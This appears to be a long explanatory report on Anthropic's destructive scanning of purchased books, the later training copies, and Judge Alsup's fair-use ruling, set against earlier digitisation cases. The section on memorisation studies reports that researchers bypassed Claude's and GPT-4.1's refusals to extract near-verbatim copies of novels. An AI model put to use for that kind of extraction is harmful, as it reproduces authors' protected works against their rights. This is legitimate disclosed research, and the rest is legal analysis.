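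Supply would have been a problem as well. At the upper rate, a batch of 50,000 books would last just over three days, so Anthropic would have needed a delivery of that size about twice a week. It would also have needed somewhere to store books that arrived faster than they could be cut, which explains the warehouse.

Even at two million books every six months, Anthropic would have needed more than 32 years to scan all 130 million books in the world. The programme covered a small part of the ambition described in the planning document.

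### Why cut the books at all?

Books can be scanned without being destroyed. Huxiu describes the usual alternative, a V-shaped cradle that supports the open book while a camera above photographs each page. Google also used a camera system, and beSpacific's *Anthropic destroyed millions of print books to build its AI models*, quoting the technology site Ars Technica, says that Google Books relied largely on a patented non-destructive process.

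Google had little choice, because it had borrowed its books from libraries. Anthropic owned its copies and could do what it liked with them.

Gülen describes destructive scanning as faster and cheaper, and Huxiu calls it much more efficient than using a cradle, but neither quantifies the difference. The assumptions in the table allow a rough estimate. A 300-page book has 150 sheets, so an operator who turns a page every five seconds needs about twelve and a half minutes to scan it. A feeder taking 100 sheets a minute needs a minute and a half, plus perhaps another minute for cutting.

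If labour costs $20 an hour, scanning a book on the cradle costs about $4.20, and cutting and feeding it costs about 80 cents. Over two million books, the difference comes to more than $6 million. This estimate leaves out the price of the equipment and assumes that one person attends each feeder the whole time. In practice an operator could probably look after several machines, which would widen the gap.

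That saving has to be weighed against the resale value of an intact book, which for most second-hand paperbacks is a few dollars at best, less the cost of storing, listing and posting each copy. Two million books, each an inch thick, would fill about 50 kilometres of shelving. For the company that scanned it, keeping a common book therefore costs more than the book is worth. Discarding the paper also later helped Anthropic's defence in court.

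Image quality is a weaker argument for cutting. A bound page curves towards the spine, which bends the lines of print and casts a shadow near the fold, while a loose sheet lies flat and gives the recognition software cleaner letters. The only figures offered for the difference are in *Why Anthropic Burned the Books*, from the Substack newsletter aicentral. The newsletter comes from a small press that has an interest in the method because it cuts up books for scanning. The press claims 1,200 dots per inch for cutting, against 300 for the alternative. But resolution depends mainly on the camera or scanner, and a good camera can photograph an intact book in great detail.

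Extra resolution would also have been of little use to Anthropic. Ordinary print is legible to recognition software at 300 dots per inch. At 1,200, each page has sixteen times as many dots. For two million books with pages of six by nine inches, uncompressed greyscale images would take up about 47 petabytes instead of about 3, and the text extracted from them would be almost the same. (A petabyte is a million gigabytes.)

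But destroying a scarce book worth $200 to save $3.30 in labour would make no financial sense, even for a buyer with no interest in preserving books. Alsup does not mention any step for setting such copies aside. However, according to p4sc4l, Turvey's deposition shows that Anthropic contracted for both destructive and non-destructive scanning. That is difficult to reconcile with Alsup's statement that Anthropic destroyed each print copy. If p4sc4l is right, valuable books are the ones most likely to have been scanned without being cut.

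## What happened to the scanned text

Anthropic stored the scanned books in its central library with the pirated ones. The library held at least six copies of the novel *The Herd*, five of them pirated. Engineers later copied some of the library's books to train language models, but many of the scanned books may never have been copied for training.

### The central library

Anthropic called the library its "research library" or "generalized data area". Tom Turvey, who ran the book buying, testified that the company would use it for research and to inform its products, according to the *Order on Fair Use*. Anthropic planned to "store everything forever", perhaps sorted into categories, and saw "no compelling reason to delete a book". Staff also built search tools for the collection and worked on improving its catalogue.

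Engineers copied books from the library for training and left the originals in place. Anthropic therefore kept both the books that nobody chose and those it had trained on and did not plan to use again. The company regarded these as a "hard resource" for other or later uses.

Anthropic probably had practical reasons for keeping everything. Engineers cannot be sure in advance which books will improve a model, so they train on different selections and compare the results. A book they reject for one model may suit the next. Storage is also cheap. At half a megabyte a book, the text of two million books takes up about one terabyte and fits on a single hard disk, although the page images need far more space.

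Anthropic may also have used the scanned text for purposes other than training. Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell, citing unsealed papers from *Bartz*, allege that Anthropic used pirated LibGen books in its guardrails, the software meant to stop Claude from repeating copyrighted text. Such software could compare Claude's answers with the original books. Scanned books would work equally well for this, but the publishers do not allege that Anthropic used them that way. Alsup noted that neither side in *Bartz* had raised the issue of copies used for filtering, and he did not rule on those copies.

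The parties in *Bartz* disagreed about whether the library was a separate use of the books. Anthropic said it had copied them only for training. The authors said the company had first built a general collection and then trained on parts of it. Alsup agreed with the authors, so a copyright owner can challenge a library copy even if no model ever trained on it.

### From the library to a trained model

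Before training a model, engineers looked through the library to see what languages the books were in, what subjects they covered and whether their authors were famous. Sometimes they opened the books and sometimes they relied on software. Alsup described four main kinds of copy that followed:

1. **The working copy.** Engineers copied the chosen books into a data mix, the selection of texts for a particular model. They tried mixes with more books, fewer books and different books, and revised their choices according to the results.
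2. **The cleaned copy.** Software removed repetitive or less useful text such as headers, footers and page numbers. Otherwise a model trained on a 300-page novel might see the title interrupt the story 150 times. Anthropic could also delete duplicates at this stage.
3. **The tokenised copies.** Software split the text into short sequences of characters, called tokens, and replaced each with a number from a dictionary that Anthropic had made. It also reduced some words to simpler forms, such as "studying" to "study". The computers then copied the tokenised text repeatedly during training.
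4. **The copy inside the model.** The authors said that the finished model kept "compressed" copies of the books it had trained on. Alsup assumed that this was true without deciding it.

Anthropic admitted that it had copied each selected book so many times that even an estimate would be impractical.

The fourth kind of copy would be inside the trained model, which consists of billions of numbers and has no file called *The Herd*. If training has fitted those numbers closely enough to a passage, the model can produce it word for word, which researchers call memorisation. Whether the numbers then legally count as a copy is a separate question.

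If engineers had selected all six copies of *The Herd*, they could have kept one and deleted the rest as duplicates. The copy they kept might have been a pirated file or the scan. The ruling does not record which copies Anthropic kept when it removed duplicates.

### Which copies the plaintiffs attack

The plaintiffs object to different parts of this process. The table compares the *Bartz* authors with two of the later complaints.

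| Copy | *Bartz* authors | Cognella | Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan in the central library | Yes | Mentions it, but claims infringement only of pirated copies | Yes, for songbooks |
| Working copy | Yes | Yes, for pirated copies | Yes, including copies for research models |
| Cleaned copy | Yes | Yes, for pirated copies | Yes |
| Tokenised copies | Yes | Yes, for pirated copies | Yes |
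| Copy inside the model | Yes, as part of training | Yes, for pirated copies | Mainly as the explanation for Claude's output |
| Claude's output to users | No | Mainly as competition for its books | Yes, for lyrics |

Cognella counts copies in the most detail, saying that every pass through the training data creates new copies of the text, so a single book could produce an enormous number of infringements. The damages would not rise in proportion, because statutory damages depend on the number of works infringed. Chicken Soup for the Soul and the Kwon plaintiffs also object to the library in their introductions, using the same sentence as Cognella.

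Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell say that Anthropic assembles a new collection of texts for each Claude model, infringing their copyrights each time, and that it keeps a repository of old data mixes. If it does keep one, Anthropic should be able to work out which scanned books went into which model.

### The removal of copyright information

The cleaning stage is also the basis for the claim that Anthropic removed copyright management information, such as copyright notices. Under section 1202 of the Copyright Act, a plaintiff must prove that the defendant removed the information intentionally and knew, or had reasonable grounds to know, that removing it would help someone infringe copyright or would conceal an infringement. An engineer who deletes a notice simply to tidy up the training data acts intentionally, but doesn't necessarily know or have reason to know that the deletion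 would have either effect.

The best evidence is still the 2021 discussion of tools for extracting text from web pages. According to Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell, Ben Mann and Jared Kaplan rejected jusText that June because it left too much "useless junk" in the text. In one internal message, employees complained that it had left an owner's name and a "© 2019" notice at the bottom of a page. They preferred another tool, Newspaper, which removed such material more reliably.

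These messages are good evidence that Anthropic removed the notices on purpose, but weaker evidence that it wanted to hide anything, since "useless junk" sounds like a complaint about data quality. The publishers reply that if Claude had learned the notices, it would have printed them beside the lyrics, showing users and copyright owners where the words came from. Cognella alleges that Anthropic wanted better training data and also had reason to know that removing the notices would make its sources harder to discover.

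The judge in *Concord I* first dismissed the music publishers' claim about copyright information, then let an amended version go ahead. According to *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC*, the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary of the later ruling, the publishers alleged that Anthropic chose the extraction tool Newspaper to keep copyright information out of Claude's answers, and the judge considered that enough to infer the required knowledge. The publishers still have to prove their factual allegations, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a claim assumes they are true.

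Alsup's account of the cleaning is more useful than web tools, which reveal little about scanned books. He confirmed that Anthropic removed headers, which in printed books often carry the author's name or the title. But the same information appears on the title and copyright pages, and Alsup did not say whether Anthropic removed those. The library scans still had every page, and Anthropic had added its own catalogue of titles and authors.

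A plaintiff would also need to point to an infringement that the removal assisted or concealed. If scanning the purchased books and training on them was lawful, there may not have been one. Cognella avoids this problem by limiting the claim to works that Anthropic downloaded.

### Which Claude models trained on scanned books

Anthropic trained on some of the scanned books. Alsup wrote that two subsets of them went into the data mixes for two language models, and that each subset was "just a fraction" of all the scanned books. He gave these as examples, so there may have been more. In a footnote, he cited the authors' expert as evidence of at least three subsets. The third may have gone into another model or into one of Anthropic's experiments on how different books affected training.

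He did not name the models or say how many books were in each subset. If Anthropic scanned two million books, a fraction of them could be 20,000 or a million. The two models may not have been public versions of Claude, since Anthropic also trains models for research.

Turvey's bulk purchases began in spring 2024 at the earliest, so Claude 1, Claude 2, Claude 2.1 and the first Claude 3 models, all released by that March, can have learned little, if anything, from Project Panama. Claude 3.5, released in June 2024, is also an unlikely candidate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is more plausible, since it came out in February 2025 and its training data ran to October 2024.

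Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell allege that Anthropic trained 15 Claude releases on their songs, from Claude 1 to Claude Opus 5, which appeared in July 2026. They do not allege that the songs came from scanned songbooks in every case, which would have been impossible for the earliest models.

Anthropic's descriptions of its training data are too general to show whether the scanned text was used to train Claude. For earlier models, it listed public information from the internet, non-public data from third parties, material from contractors and data it generated itself. For Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5, both released in June 2026, it referred to "public and private datasets" along with web pages and text written by other models. The private datasets could include scanned books, but the term could also cover many other kinds of data.

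More precise records exist. During *Bartz*, Anthropic gave the authors a spreadsheet showing what went into various data mixes, then took it back in April 2025. The two sides were still arguing about it when Alsup ruled that June. Anthropic had also objected to providing information about copies it made for purposes other than training its commercial models. Alsup held the gaps in the evidence against the company, but his ruling did not make the missing figures public.

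The authors had asked to represent two groups of copyright owners, one for pirated books and one for books that Anthropic had bought, scanned and used in training. Representing the second group would have required a way to identify those books. The settlement list can't be used for this because it covers only pirated books.

### What the memorisation studies found

Several plaintiffs cite research on whether language models can reproduce the books they trained on. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three competing models on 13 books in August and September 2025. The researchers gave each model a short passage from the start of a book, asked it to continue and then kept asking for more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers had to bypass their safeguards. Google's Gemini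 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 complied without that step.

The researchers counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly and came in the right order. By that measure, Claude reproduced 95.8 per cent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Gemini produced 76.8 per cent, Grok 70.3 per cent and GPT-4.1 4 per cent. Claude also reproduced more than 94 per cent of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*.

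These were the most striking results, and most of the experiments on books still in copyright yielded 10 per cent or less. All four models failed the first step for *The Duchess War*, a historical romance. They also failed it for a novel published in July 2025, after their training data ended, as would be expected if the other results came from memorisation. The researchers used different settings for each model and warned against treating the figures as a ranking. Reproducing *Harry Potter* from Claude cost about $120, far more than a copy of the book.

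Cognella cites what is probably an earlier version of this study, with a different title and a figure of 92.3 per cent for *Harry Potter*. Cognella calls the results for Claude "severe" but does not mention that two of the five books it lists, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*, are out of copyright in the United States. Near-complete copies of two protected novels are still strong evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had memorised them.

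Cognella also relies on *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026), which did not test Claude. The researchers trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 further to turn plot summaries into prose, then gave them summaries of passages from 81 other books. The models reproduced up to 85–90 per cent of a book. Training on Haruki Murakami's novels alone led them to reproduce text by more than 30 unrelated authors, whereas training on computer-generated stories had little effect. This suggests that the models had already memorised the books and that the extra training made the text easier to retrieve.

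The 85–90 per cent figure needs careful interpretation because Liu and colleagues asked for each passage 100 times and counted every matching run of five or more words. In the tests across different authors, these runs covered about half of a book's words on average, and 77 per cent of the matched words were in runs of only five to nine words. In the best case, GPT-4o reproduced 69 per cent of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of more than 50 words.

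*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, a legal paper published in July 2026, states that researchers can extract "at least some copyrighted works verbatim".

Ahmed and colleagues told Anthropic about the Claude results in September 2025 and say the company acknowledged their message. By 29 November, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in the Claude app, but the researchers do not say their findings were the reason. The model is now several generations old, and its results may not apply to newer versions.

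### Did the memorised text come from scanned books?

The studies cannot show whether Claude learned a book from a scan. Ahmed and colleagues compared Claude's answers with pirated texts from Books3. A match shows that Claude had seen the same words, but they could have come from Books3, another pirate library, a website or a scanned second-hand paperback. Anthropic could probably have obtained *Harry Potter* from all four sources.

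Cognella says that Liu and colleagues have settled the question in favour of piracy. The researchers found 80 of their 81 books in Books3 or LibGen. They also searched two huge collections of web text for the passages that the models had reproduced. About 90 per cent of the passages longer than 150 words had no exact match, but only about 13 per cent were still missing when the researchers ignored capitalisation and punctuation. Cognella leaves out the second figure, which shows that most of the long passages were on the web in nearly identical form. But Liu and colleagues describe their findings as "strong circumstantial evidence" for pirated sources, and the findings concern other companies' models.

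They also found that models reproduced more text from books with more ratings on Goodreads, a website for readers. Popular books appear in many places, so their text may be repeated many times in a model's training data. An obscure book that Anthropic bought and scanned once is probably much less likely to be memorised.

A better test would use books that Anthropic scanned but did not pirate. Three appear in *Bartz*: Andrea Bartz's *We Were Never Here* and *The Spare Room*, and Kirk Wallace Johnson's *The Fishermen and the Dragon*. If a Claude model reproduced long passages from one of these books, and those passages were not on the web, a scan would be the most likely source. It would be stronger evidence if the model also reproduced text-recognition errors found only in Anthropic's scan, but checking for them would require access to the file. Ahmed and colleagues tested none of the three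 books.

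## Why a judge held the scanning of purchased books lawful

On 23 June 2025 Judge Alsup ruled in the *Order on Fair Use* that scanning the printed copy of *The Herd* and training Anthropic's models on the book were fair use, but that keeping pirated copies of it in a permanent library was not. He gave a separate reason for each ruling, and his reason for approving the scan had almost nothing to do with AI.

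### Training copies, pirated files and scans

Alsup approved the training copies because Anthropic used the books to build something very different from a book. He called that purpose "quintessentially transformative" and compared a language model to a reader who hopes to become a writer. The authors objected that the models had memorised their creative expression. Alsup answered that people memorise good writing too, and nobody expects them to pay each time they recall it.

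The authors did not allege that Claude had given users infringing text, and Alsup wrote that such an allegation would have made this a different case. He assumed that Claude would help people write books that competed with the authors' own, but held that the Copyright Act does not protect authors from such competition. He reasoned that teaching schoolchildren to write well would also produce competing books.

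Alsup refused to excuse the pirated files because he considered building a permanent library a separate use, and Anthropic had taken books without paying when it could have bought them. He doubted that anyone could justify pirating a book that was on sale, even to train a model and delete the file immediately afterwards. He did not have to settle that point, because Anthropic had kept files it no longer wanted for training. Anthropic also undermined its position by telling him at the hearing, "You can't just bless yourself by saying I have a research purpose".

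Anthropic argued that training justified the steps leading up to it, including the scanning. Alsup rejected that argument and relied on a narrower one. He reasoned that Anthropic had bought each printed book and replaced it with a file that took up less space and was easier to search, so the law should treat keeping the file like keeping the printed book in Anthropic's library.

This reasoning protects a scan even if Anthropic never trained a model on it. The scan would also remain lawful if a higher court decided that training was not fair use, though Anthropic could then do much less with it. But the reasoning covers only the scan itself, and any further copy needs its own justification. Alsup declined to rule on copies that engineers had made from the library for purposes other than training. Hundreds of engineers had access to the library, and he wrote that Anthropic had "dodged discovery"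 about these copies.

### Why owning the book was not enough

The first-sale doctrine, in section 109(a), allowed Anthropic to pulp its printed copy of *The Herd*, but it did not allow the scan. The section overrides the copyright owner's right to control distribution under section 106(3). It does not mention the reproduction right under section 106(1), and the PDF on Anthropic's server is a new copy.

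Anthropic made a copy even though it later threw away the pages, because the loose sheets and the file both existed when scanning finished. *Capitol Records, LLC v. ReDigi Inc* (Leval, 2018), a federal appeals ruling on second-hand digital music, rejected the idea that deleting an original cancels out the copying.

Alsup therefore used the first-sale doctrine only to establish that Anthropic was entitled to keep the printed book or dispose of it whenever it liked. Anthropic still needed fair use to justify the scan.

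### The four factors

Alsup applied the four fair-use factors separately to each kind of copy.

| Factor | Training copies | Scans of purchased books | Pirated library files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the use | For fair use | Strongly for | Against |
| Nature of the work | Against | Slightly against | Against |
| Amount copied | For | For | Against |
| Effect on the market | For | Neutral | Against |
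| Result | Fair use | Fair use | Not fair use |

Alsup separated the text of a book from its physical form. The space a book takes up is a property of the paper, and a search provides information about the text. Neither is part of the author's creative expression, so he concluded that a company that changes only how much space a book takes up and whether it can be searched takes nothing that copyright reserves to the author.

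His closest precedent for a company copying its own library to save space was a hypothetical remark in the Texaco case, which Texaco lost. Judge Pierre Leval wrote in his 1992 ruling that copying purchased articles onto microfilm for that purpose might have been transformative.

Alsup gave little weight to Anthropic's commercial motive. He accepted that the company benefited from the scanning, since it would not otherwise have done it, but he thought it more important that Anthropic had already paid for permanent copies and did not sell or share the scans.

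The authors might have wanted to charge more for digital copies than for printed ones, and Alsup assumed that they could have done so if the law had barred the scanning. But he cited *Kirtsaeng v. John Wiley & Sons*, a 2013 Supreme Court decision that copyright includes no right to charge different buyers different prices for the same book. The student in that case had resold textbooks bought cheaply abroad and made no new copies, so the decision is better authority for buying books second-hand than for scanning them.

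The **nature of the work** factor counted slightly against Anthropic. All the authors' books, including the non-fiction, contained original expression, and Alsup accepted that Anthropic had chosen them for the quality of that expression. Judges rarely decide a case on this factor.

**Amount.** Copying a whole book usually counts against fair use, but Alsup held that Anthropic had copied exactly as much as it needed because it wanted a complete replacement for the printed book.

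Alsup called the market-effect factor neutral because he had already decided that the Copyright Act did not entitle the authors to the sales they lost through the scanning. He accepted that they lost sales because he assumed that Anthropic would have bought new digital copies directly from them if it had not been able to buy and scan used books.

Because Alsup assumed that digital sales were lost, the ruling is hard to attack with better evidence of those losses. But his finding on this factor depends on his legal conclusion that they don't count. An appeals court that disagreed could have reversed him on this factor without questioning any of his facts.

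The authors also seemed to argue that Anthropic could pass on unauthorised digital copies more easily than printed ones. Alsup found nothing to suggest that Anthropic intended to redistribute the scans or could not protect them from outsiders. He added that the authors could sue over any copies that did reach outsiders.

### Payment, replacement and secrecy

Most of the judge's analysis relies on the facts that Anthropic paid for each book, replaced each printed copy with a single file, and kept that file inside the company.

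The main difference between the scans and the pirated files is that Anthropic paid for the books it scanned. Buying *The Herd* entitled Anthropic to keep a copy in its library, while downloading it from LibGen did not. It did not matter how much Anthropic paid, or that the money went to a bookseller rather than to the author, Andrea Bartz.

Alsup had little concern about the reproduction right because each scan had entirely replaced a printed copy, which he called an "unusual situation". In his view, this made the scanning more clearly transformative than the copying in the earlier cases he relied on, where the number of copies had risen by at least one.

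That count includes only the library copy. Anthropic made many more copies during training, and their legality depends on Alsup's separate ruling that training was fair use.

Finally, there was no evidence that Anthropic had shown, shared or sold the scans outside the company. Alsup contrasted this with Napster, a file-sharing service whose users copied music from one another. Napster argued that its users were only moving music they owned to a more convenient place, but the service multiplied the copies and gave them to strangers. Anthropic's similar argument would have failed if it had put its scan of *The Herd* online.

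### How earlier courts treated digitised copies

The best-known rulings on digital copies of books and music come from the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. Alsup relied on several of them, although they did not bind him because his court is in the Ninth Circuit.

In *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014), the defendants were universities that had worked with Google to digitise their libraries. Their shared collection contained more than ten million works and had about 80 member institutions, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Authors Guild, Inc. v. HathiTrust*. The court approved a full-text search tool because searching a book serves a different purpose from reading it, according to *Google Books Round 86* (2014), an account of the decision on the law blog The Laboratorium. The court also let the universities provide digital copies to people who could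 not read print.

The universities' third use of the scans was to preserve books that might be lost. This use is the most like Anthropic's, because a preservation copy stands in for the printed book. The appeals court did not decide whether it was fair. It sent the question back to the trial judge to determine whether the plaintiffs were entitled to raise it, according to the Association of Research Libraries (ARL, 2014). Alsup overstated the appeals court's decision when he listed insurance against loss among the fair uses in the Google Books cases.

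A year later, in *Authors Guild v. Google*, the Second Circuit approved Google's scanning of tens of millions of books, its search tool and its display of short extracts called snippets, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Authors Guild v. Google, Inc*. The judges accepted that authors might lose some sales because of the tool. But a reader piecing together a book from snippets would get something "cumbersome, disjointed, and incomplete", as quoted by the U.S. Copyright Office, and so would have little reason to do this instead of buying the book.

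These decisions help Anthropic because the defendants scanned entire books without permission and won. But they don't match its case exactly, because Google and the universities used their scans to give the public something new, while Anthropic's search tools served its own staff.

#### ReDigi and second-hand music files

ReDigi made a one-for-one argument in 2018 and lost. The company ran an online market where people could resell songs bought from Apple's iTunes store. To avoid making an extra copy, its software cut each song into blocks of about 4,000 bytes. It copied one block at a time and deleted that block from the seller's computer before sending it to ReDigi's server, so the complete song was never in both places at once.

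Judge Leval, who had also written the Texaco trial ruling and the Google decision, held that ReDigi's process still reproduced the song, because storing it on a new device made a new copy regardless of what ReDigi had deleted. Sellers could also cheat by keeping a duplicate on a memory stick that the software did not check.

ReDigi's fair use defense failed because it sold the songs to people who might otherwise have bought them from the record companies. Anthropic didn't resell its scans, and other parts of Leval's opinion support its position. In a footnote, he wrote that copying a customer's music to ReDigi's server purely for storage would probably be fair use. He also suggested that a defendant has a better case when it delivers a work in a more convenient form to someone already entitled to receive it, as a company does when it scans books it owns.

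#### The Internet Archive's lending library

*Hachette Book Group, Inc. v. Internet Archive*, a 2024 decision of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, is the most difficult precedent for Anthropic. The Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library, scanned printed books and lent the scans to readers online. Many of the books came from Better World Books, the second-hand seller that Anthropic reportedly also used. After scanning, a partner organisation stored the paper copies in shipping containers.

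The Archive normally lent no more digital copies at once than there were printed copies in storage. It argued that each borrower took the place of someone who could have borrowed the printed book. From 2018 it also counted printed copies held by partner libraries, and for about twelve weeks in 2020 it lifted the limit and let up to 10,000 people borrow the same title.

Four publishers sued over 127 books and won. The judges agreed with the Archive that its lending was not commercial, but held that the one-for-one rule made no difference. Readers used the scans for the same purpose as the originals, and the free scans competed with the publishers' own e-books.

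Anthropic can point out that it did not lend its scans to anyone. But the judges also wrote, more broadly, that putting a work into a new medium is derivative, not transformative, and gave turning a novel into an e-book as a standard example. This directly contradicts Alsup. A derivative work is an adaptation, such as a translation or a film, and section 106(2) gives the copyright owner the exclusive right to make one.

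Alsup, by contrast, held that scanning a book neither adds nor removes creative material, so the scan isn't a derivative work. He also noted that the *Bartz* authors had conceded they were not making a claim about derivative works, although that argument was central to the publishers' victory over the Internet Archive.

Alsup cited neither *ReDigi* nor *Hachette*. The Authors Guild's *Mixed Decision in Anthropic AI Case* says the two cases firmly establish that converting a work to another format is not transformative. That is a good reading of *Hachette* but too strong for *ReDigi*, given what Leval wrote about storage. Alsup and the Second Circuit both cited *Texaco*, but for opposite conclusions. Alsup relied on its remark about microfilm, while the Second Circuit quoted a passage saying that a new physical form does not transform the work inside it.

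| Case | What happened to the original | Who could use the copy | Fair use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HathiTrust* (2014) | Libraries kept it | Anyone could search it; people unable to read print could get the full text | Yes |
| *Google* (2015) | Libraries kept it | Anyone could search it and see snippets | Yes |
| *ReDigi* (2018) | Software deleted it | The buyer got the whole song | No |
| *Hachette* (2024) | It stayed in storage | Borrowers got the whole book | No |
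| *Bartz*, purchased books (2025) | Contractors destroyed it | Anthropic's staff | Yes |

These results depend much more on whether the defendant supplied ordinary readers or listeners with a substitute for the work than on whether it destroyed the original. Google won without destroying the originals, and ReDigi lost even though it deleted them. Anthropic did not use its scans to supply a substitute, so Alsup's result fits the earlier cases better than his emphasis on destruction does.

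### What if Anthropic had kept the paper?

Alsup relied on the destruction of the print books under the first and third fair use factors and again when he weighed all four together, though he did not say it was essential. If Anthropic had kept the print books, he could not have said that the digital copies replaced them.

Anthropic would probably still have won if it had stored the printed books in a sealed warehouse instead of destroying them. Alsup approved of several earlier uses that had increased the number of copies, and called Anthropic's conduct "even more clearly" transformative than those. This suggests an extra copy would have weakened the defence without necessarily defeating it. A book left in storage also wouldn't reduce the author's sales any more than a destroyed one.

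It would have been less certain that the scanning was lawful if employees had continued to use the printed copies. One person could then have read *The Herd* on paper while another read the scan, giving Anthropic two usable books for the price of one. That would have been closer to what Texaco did when it copied articles for its employees' desks.

Reselling or donating the books after scanning would have been even riskier. The new owner would have had the printed book and Anthropic would have had the text, all from a single original sale. The first-sale doctrine would have permitted the resale, but Anthropic could no longer have said that the scan replaced the printed copy.

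Another defence might have worked without destroying the print books. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), a software company bought game cartridges and copied their code to learn how to make compatible games. The Ninth Circuit held that the copying was fair use because it was a necessary step towards a legitimate purpose. A developer that scanned purchased books, trained on all of them and then deleted the scans could make a similar argument. Anthropic's argument would have been weaker because it kept every scan, including those it did not use for training.

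### Objections to the ruling

One objection is that Alsup's reasoning gives a company a stronger defence if it pulps a book after scanning it than if it gives the book to a school. The Internet Archive lost even though it kept its paper copies and made no profit, while Anthropic won after destroying its copies for commercial reasons.

The reply is that copyright protects the author's market, not the paper. A donated book may replace a sale, which a pulped book can't do. The Internet Archive lost because it gave whole books to the public, not because it kept the originals. This explains why the cases came out differently, but it doesn't justify favoring destruction over sealed storage, which protects the author's sales equally well. A later judge could remove the incentive to destroy books by asking only whether the original remains in use.

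A more practical complaint is that Andrea Bartz receives nothing when a company buys a used copy of *The Herd*, and that the scan may replace a digital sale that would have paid her. The Authors Guild points out that authors sell print, electronic and audio rights separately, and argues that the Copyright Act was meant to encourage this. Alsup's ruling lets a buyer of the printed book make an electronic version for the cost of scanning it.

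Alsup starts from the first-sale doctrine, under which the author has no claim on later sales once someone has paid for the book new. Anyone can buy a used copy, read it many times and keep it forever without paying the author again. This fully answers the complaint about buying second-hand but only partly answers the one about scanning, because, as Leval observed in *ReDigi*, printed books wear out and digital files do not. A library that wants *The Herd* on its shelves for a century may need to buy it several times, while Anthropic needs to buy it once.

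Critics can also argue that a permanent corporate library is a new use of the books, not just a new format. No employee could search two million printed books for a phrase, and hundreds of engineers could not use the same paperback at once. A critic quoted in Publishers Weekly's *Federal Judge Rules AI Training Is Fair Use in Anthropic Copyright Case* objected that human readers do not copy every book they read and store the copies forever for commercial purposes. Section 108 of the Copyright Act limits libraries to a small number of copies for purposes such as preservation and replacement, and it would be odd if a technology company could copy far more.

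Anthropic could reply that companies have always been free to keep the books they buy, and that search was the feature that made Google's scanning fair. Section 108 supplements fair use, so a company can rely on fair use even where section 108 doesn't apply. Alsup also limited what Anthropic could do with its library by refusing to give blanket approval to the copies engineers might make from it.

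This objection is the hardest of the three to answer. Alsup treated the scan as a mere replacement for the printed book when he considered whether Anthropic was entitled to it, but as usefully different from the book when he called it transformative. The more valuable the digital library is to Anthropic, the less convincing the claim that only the format has changed. Critics would still need to show that this extra value comes from something the Copyright Act reserves to authors, and private searching probably doesn't qualify.

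### How much weight the ruling carries

Alsup is a trial judge, so his ruling binds no other judge, even in his own court. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell University, told Law360 that the ruling offered a framework for judges who favour AI innovation but don't want to give developers "a blank check".

The Authors Guild had "no doubt" that an appeals court would reverse the rulings on training and scanning, but the case settled before any appeals court could consider them. The scanning ruling's conflict with *Hachette* gave the authors a serious argument, but the Ninth Circuit would not have had to follow a decision from New York.

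Commentators have also disagreed about whether Alsup's approval of training covered pirated books. He approved the training copies as a group, and treated the pirated library files from which some of them were made as a separate infringement. The Authors Guild also understood him to have approved training on both purchased and pirated books. Tech Policy Press' *In Copyright Wins for Anthropic and Meta, Judges Leave Ample Room* calls the ruling "extremely narrow" and says that it applies only to books Anthropic bought and digitised. That is true of his ruling on the format change but not of his ruling on training.

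Another reason for caution is that Alsup decided fair use early, at Anthropic's request. The Authors Guild wrongly says he insisted on doing so, but its complaint that the two sides had not finished gathering evidence has some merit. Alsup had no evidence that scans had left the company, and he knew little about what engineers did with them apart from training. A plaintiff with better records on either point could present a different case.

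Another plaintiff could also argue that a scan is an unauthorised derivative work, a claim the *Bartz* authors gave up. Oppenheim + Zebrak, the firm now representing the music publishers in their suit against Anthropic, helped represent the publishers in *Hachette*.

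## What the publishers can still claim and where their cases stand

Most of the plaintiffs suing Anthropic could win even if Judge Alsup was right about the scanning, because their main arguments concern other things. They seek lost licence fees, object to competition from Claude and to lyrics in its answers, and accuse Anthropic of stripping out copyright notices and pirating books. Only some of these arguments help a copyright owner whose book Anthropic bought and scanned. In the rulings reported since June 2025, no judge has revisited the scanning of purchased books.

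### Lost licence fees

In *Concord II*, Concord Music Group and its co-plaintiffs argue that unlicensed training deprives them of a licensing fee and lowers the price other AI companies will pay. They say they have begun to license songs for use with AI.

The argument is partly circular. An owner can charge for a use only if the law requires permission for it, and the court has to decide whether it does when a defendant pleads fair use. Alsup accepted that a market for training licences might develop, but held that the Copyright Act does not entitle authors to it. In March 2025, Judge Eumi Lee, who is hearing both *Concord* cases, refused to define a licensing market while the fair-use question was open, according to Barry Sookman's *AI copyright litigation recent legal developments* (2025). The publishers had asked her to restrict Anthropic's use of their lyrics before trial.

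Some courts have avoided this circular reasoning by asking whether people already buy and sell licences for the use in question. In 1994 the appeals court in the Texaco case counted lost licence fees against Texaco, partly because publishers already had a workable system for selling permission to photocopy articles. Copyright Alliance (2026), a group that represents copyright owners, argues in a brief against OpenAI that there are now "robust" licensing markets for AI training, a claim that each new deal makes easier to prove.

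Anthropic's Tom Turvey asked major publishers about licences and then bought printed copies instead, so a publisher could argue that Anthropic scanned books in place of taking a licence it had considered. But Judge Alsup knew this and still held that sales lost through the scanning did not count, so the publisher would have to persuade another judge that Alsup was wrong about the law.

### Competition from Claude's output

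On 25 June 2025, two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided *Kadrey v. Meta*. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), Chhabria found the training highly transformative and said the authors therefore had to win decisively on market harm. They had no evidence of such harm, so Meta won.

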